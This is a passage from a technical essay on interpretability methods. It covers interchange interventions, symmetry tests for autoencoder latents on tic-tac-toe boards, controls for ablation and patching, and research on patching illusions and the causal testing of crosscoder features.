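A patch is informative if we know beforehand what it should do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) derives such predictions from a simple algorithm that the network may implement. The researcher first states which part of the network holds each variable of the algorithm. An interchange intervention then patches that part's activations from a donor into a receiver. The researcher makes the same replacement in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

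In their example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. If the receiver is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the donor is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, its first pair doesn't match. Copying that result into the receiver makes both results "no match", so the answer should become "true". With three shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of receiver and donor. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand and verified that it behaves like the algorithm under these interventions.

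Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree. If the donor is always the same input as the receiver, the interventions change nothing in the network, and this share is just the network's ordinary accuracy. Copying a latent between boards on which it has the same value also changes nothing in the network.

For tic-tac-toe, the orbit reading corresponds to an algorithm with two variables, the orbit $O$ and the pose $p$. Let $m(O)$ be the best move on the orbit's reference board. The algorithm then outputs $p\,m(O)$. With a donor that has orbit $O'$ and pose $p'$, the predictions are:

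- Patching only the orbit gives $p\,m(O')$.
- Patching only the pose gives $p'\,m(O)$.

Researchers have to choose the reference boards before the test, unless they use a donor whose set of best moves is the same in every orientation. One such donor is the board with X in two opposite corners and O in the centre. Patching this board's orbit into a position where O must block on one edge should spread the preference for O's move over all four edges.

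Donors can also show how specific a latent is. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, if donors with two Xs in corners all have the same effect and come from many orbits, the latent probably encodes the number of Xs in corners rather than the orbit.

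### Six tests

The first three tests change the board and record the latent's activation. The other three change the activations and record the network's moves.

1. Move one mark so that the orbit changes but the numbers of marks in corners, on edges and in the centre don't.
2. Add marks so that the counts change but the pattern of interest remains.
3. Change whose turn it is and keep the board.
4. Ablate or patch the latent on $x$ and on $gx$, and check whether the effect on the move scores turns with the board.
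5. Patch the activations that seem to encode the pose, and check whether the move turns while its type stays the same.
6. Ablate the latent, and measure whether the network's moves on symmetric boards correspond less often.

The table gives the predictions for the three board changes. The pattern is two Xs in adjacent corners, and the added marks do not change the number of Xs in corners.

| What the latent encodes | Move one mark | Add marks | Change the turn |
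|---|---|---|---|
| The whole orbit | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Two Xs in adjacent corners, in any orientation | Changes | Same | Same |
| Two opponent's marks in adjacent corners (relative frame) | Changes | Same | Changes |
| The number of Xs in corners | Same | Same | Same |
| The number of marks | Same | Changes | Same |
| The player to move | Same | Same | Changes |

Each row has a different combination of results. But these tests only show what activates the latent, and the network may not use it.

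To test its use, let $E(x)$ be the list of changes in the move scores when we ablate the latent on $x$. If the latent has the same role in every orientation, then

$$E(gx) = K(g)\,E(x),$$

where $K(g)$ moves each square's value to the corresponding square on the turned board.

We can work out when this must hold. Suppose that $h(gx) = R(g)h(x)$ and that the later layers are equivariant, so that turning their input by $R(g)$ turns the move scores by $K(g)$. Ablation on $gx$ leaves the vector $R(g)h(x) - f(gx)\,d$. For the effect to turn with the board, it is enough that this equals the turned version of the ablated vector for $x$, which is $R(g)\big(h(x) - f(x)\,d\big)$. If the latent has the same nonzero activation on both boards, the two are equal exactly when

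$$R(g)\,d = d.$$

This condition applies to the decoder direction, whereas the earlier condition for an invariant latent applied to the encoder direction. A latent can meet the encoder condition and fail the decoder condition, so a shared latent may push the network towards the same fixed square in every orientation.

The predictions for the last three tests depend on how the network uses the latent:

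| Use of the latent | Effect of ablation on $x$ and $gx$ | Patching the pose | Correspondence of moves after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same role in every orientation | Turns with the board | The move turns and its type stays the same | Unchanged if the rest of the network is equivariant |
| Favours the same square in every orientation | Stays on that square | No clear prediction | Usually falls |
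| Each orientation has its own latent | Appears on only one board if we ablate one latent | Requires exchanging the latents themselves | Falls unless we ablate the whole family |
| Not used | None on either board | No clear prediction | Unchanged |

The prediction for correspondence in the first row follows from the calculation above. If the rest of the network is equivariant, ablating a latent that encodes the symmetry changes both boards in corresponding ways, even if it ruins the moves. Moves correspond less often only if other parts of the network depend on the orientation and have more influence once the latent is gone.

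A pose patch should change only the pose latents or directions, identified on other orbits, and leave the shared latents at their values for $x$. Replacing the whole activation vector on $x$ with the one on $gx$ may well turn the move, but it doesn't show that the network stores the pose separately. The best evidence would come from combining a patch that changes the type of move but not its orientation with a pose patch that changes only the orientation.

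### The battery on one position

Let $x$ be the board with X in the two top corners and O in the centre, and let $gx$ be the same board after a clockwise quarter turn. O must block on the top edge in $x$ and on the right edge in $gx$. All the activations and scores in this example are invented.

Compare two possible latents, A and B, which have the same encoder direction but different decoder directions. Their activations are therefore identical:

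| Board | Activation of A and B |
|---|---|
| $x$ | 3.0 |
| $gx$ | 3.0 |
| $x$ with the top right X moved to the bottom right | 0 |
| $x$ with an X added on the left edge and an O in the bottom left corner | 2.8 |
| $x$ with a prompt that gives X the next move | 2.9 |

Moving the X gives the matched board from earlier, with the two Xs in opposite corners. The two extra marks raise the total from three to five, and O still has to block on the top edge. The results fit a latent that represents two Xs in adjacent corners by their symbol rather than as "mine" or "yours".

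Now ablate each latent. The next table shows the effects on the scores of the six legal moves, after subtracting the average change. (A constant added to every score wouldn't alter the probabilities.)

| Square on $x$ | Corresponding square on $gx$ | Effect of A or B on $x$ | Effect of A on $gx$ | Effect of B on $gx$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top edge | Right edge | −2.0 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| Right edge | Bottom edge | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
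| Bottom edge | Left edge | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Left edge | Top edge | +0.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 |
| Bottom left corner | Top left corner | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Bottom right corner | Bottom left corner | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

The effect of A turns with the board, while B supports the top edge on both boards. A relative error puts a number on the difference:

$$\frac{\lVert E(gx) - K(g)E(x) \rVert}{\lVert E(x) \rVert}.$$

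The error is 0.11 for A and 1.47 for B. A latent that affects $x$ but not $gx$ would have an error of 1. If the latent affects neither board, the error is undefined, so researchers should first check that its effect on $x$ is larger than that of a random control.

To test pose, suppose we replace the pose activations on $x$ with those from $gx$ and leave A unchanged. If O's choice changes from the top edge to the right edge, O is still choosing the blocking move, but in the orientation of $gx$. If we instead replace only A's value with its value on the opposite-corner board, O should lose its strong preference for the top edge.

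Finally, suppose the top edge originally leads the bottom edge by 2.4 points on $x$, and the right edge leads the left edge by 2.2 points on $gx$. After we ablate A, the bottom edge leads by 0.2 on $x$ and the left edge leads by 0.1 on $gx$. Both moves lose the game, but they still correspond. After we ablate B, the network plays the bottom edge on $x$ but still plays the right edge on $gx$, so the moves no longer correspond. In this example, only ablating B, the latent tied to a fixed square, lowers the correspondence.

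### Results that remain ambiguous

If the activation doesn't change in any of the three board tests, the latent may count Xs in corners or be active on every board. Moving an X from a corner to an edge would distinguish these readings. If moving a mark and adding marks both change the activation, the latent may encode the orbit or a larger pattern that includes one of the newly filled squares. Researchers need to test several additions on different squares to tell which it encodes.

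An effect that rotates with the board doesn't show that a latent encodes the orbit either, because a latent that encodes the number of marks could produce such an effect. For instance, it could raise the score of every winning square late in the game. The board tests have to rule this out.

The example position can't separate the symmetry groups C4 and D4. Reflecting it left to right leaves it unchanged, so the four rotations already produce every board in its D4 orbit. To test reflections separately, researchers need a position whose mirror image isn't one of its rotations.

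In tic-tac-toe, a prompt that gives the turn to the wrong player describes an impossible position, and the latent may respond to the impossibility. When Nagar and Tan gave their models boards that legal play can't reach, probes distinguished them perfectly from legal boards at every layer. The models still answered with ordinary moves, so a normal answer doesn't show that the activations are normal. Chess avoids this problem, as the earlier pair of openings showed.

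### Controls for the interventions

An autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the activation vector with the reconstruction can change the move before we edit any latent. The missing part may also contain the pose. To keep it, write $h = \hat{h} + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error, and add only the intended change:

$$h' = h + \sum_i (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

Here $f_i'$ is the new value of latent $i$. If no value changes, $h'$ is exactly $h$.

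Removing any large enough vector can disturb a network, so ablating the control latents should remove a vector of the same length as ablating the tested latents does. The control latents should also be active as often as the tested latents, and active on both $x$ and $gx$. For patching, the corresponding control is an unrelated donor, as in Nagar and Tan's experiment.

Testing thousands of latents one by one takes a lot of compute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) approximates the effect of ablating a latent with integrated gradients, a method that uses derivatives of the output. This approximation can help select latents, but the final test should use actual ablations on new orbits.

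The layer also matters, as the edits to OthelloGPT's board representation showed. Researchers should repeat the test at several layers, and if they edit several layers at once, they should do the same in the controls.

Backup pathways can also hide an effect. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier evidence that normally inactive components can take over when another component fails. One can check for this by holding the later components at their original activations and measuring the latent's direct effect on the scores. If ablation has a direct effect but no total effect, later components have compensated.

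Finally, an intervention can produce a combination of activations that no real input would. A value from a real donor is usually safer than an arbitrary one, but it may still conflict with the rest of the receiver's activations. Geiger and colleagues assign meanings only to values that some input produces. Similarly, Lee and colleagues edited OthelloGPT only towards legal boards, and only when the edit should change the set of legal moves.

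### The dispute over subspace patching

A patch along a direction can change the output as intended even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output $y$:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network returns $x$, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. $h_2$ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

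Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1) and the output from 1 to 3. The difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs determined the size of the patch, and the patch then activated $h_2$. This direction therefore appears to have carried the input, although $h_3$ hasn't changed.

They found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, the model should predict "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, using distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the output. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means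 that the preference reversed.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| A whole multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
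| Only the part of that direction that later weights can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction in the MLP layer moved the model towards the wrong name, but replacing the whole layer didn't. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output ignores. When they did the same for a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained. In these results, a patch could also shift the scores considerably while rarely changing the top prediction, so scores are a better measure than switched moves.

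Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the three-value network, because rotating the hidden coordinates makes the supposedly illusory direction the faithful one, but they argue that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

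For shared latents, the danger is greatest when researchers fit the pose directions by their effect on the move. An autoencoder learns its decoder directions from reconstruction, so its training doesn't select for this kind of effect, though it can still occur. In either case, researchers can patch the whole component, and then patch only the part of the direction that later weights read. If patching the whole component does nothing and patching only that part loses most of the effect, the direction is weak evidence for how the network normally works, even if we don't call it an illusion.

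### Reproducible features that fail a causal test

Finding the same latents in several training runs doesn't show that the network uses them. Fujisawa and Kondo tested this directly in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (ICML 2026). They compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Crosscoders trained on both models found features that appeared specific to one of them, and these features passed a test of reproducibility across random seeds.

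The researchers then ablated the features in 100 paired trials and compared the results with random ablations of the same magnitude. The features failed this test of causal specificity. A sample of 100 can miss small effects, but the features' reproducibility was not evidence that they played a role in the task.

Two further controls used the original model on both sides. When both sides received identical activations, none of the 12 crosscoders found any model-specific features. When the two sides received different halves of the data, they found 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the real comparison, and these were about as reproducible. The selection method therefore responds to differences in the data as well as differences between models.

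A study of symmetry could use the same kind of control. Researchers would treat matched boards from different orbits as if they were symmetric pairs and select "shared" latents in the usual way. If these pairs produce nearly as many latents as the real symmetric pairs, the selection mostly reflects the matched properties.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared small transformers trained with different random seeds. In the later layers, at least 98 per cent of autoencoder latents in one network had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best similarity was 0.89. But predictions about the causal effects of components in one network did not transfer reliably to another, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. Networks can therefore work differently even when their decoder directions match closely.

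Some crosscoder features do affect behaviour. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report a compact set of features that mediate tool use in Qwen2.5-3B. Their model, task and type of crosscoder all differ from Fujisawa and Kondo's, so the two results are compatible, and each set of features needs its own causal test.

### What published experiments cover

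No published study appears to have run all of these tests on latents shared by symmetric inputs. Nagar and Tan came closest to moving one mark, but they patched the whole activation vector at the answer position, so they can't attribute the change to particular latents. Stander and colleagues ran causal tests with clear predictions on coset neurons, but similar results later appeared in networks that can't use cosets. Such tests need to be run where the competing readings predict different results.

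Editing single squares in OthelloGPT already provides indirect evidence about equivariant effects. Because the edited model predicts the altered board's legal moves almost perfectly, matching edits to a board and to the same board rotated by 180 degrees should have matching effects on which moves the model predicts as legal. But each square has its own direction, so this is evidence for an equivariant family of directions and not for a latent shared between the two boards. The tests for shared latents, for separate pose activations and for loss of equivariance after ablation still seem to be missing.
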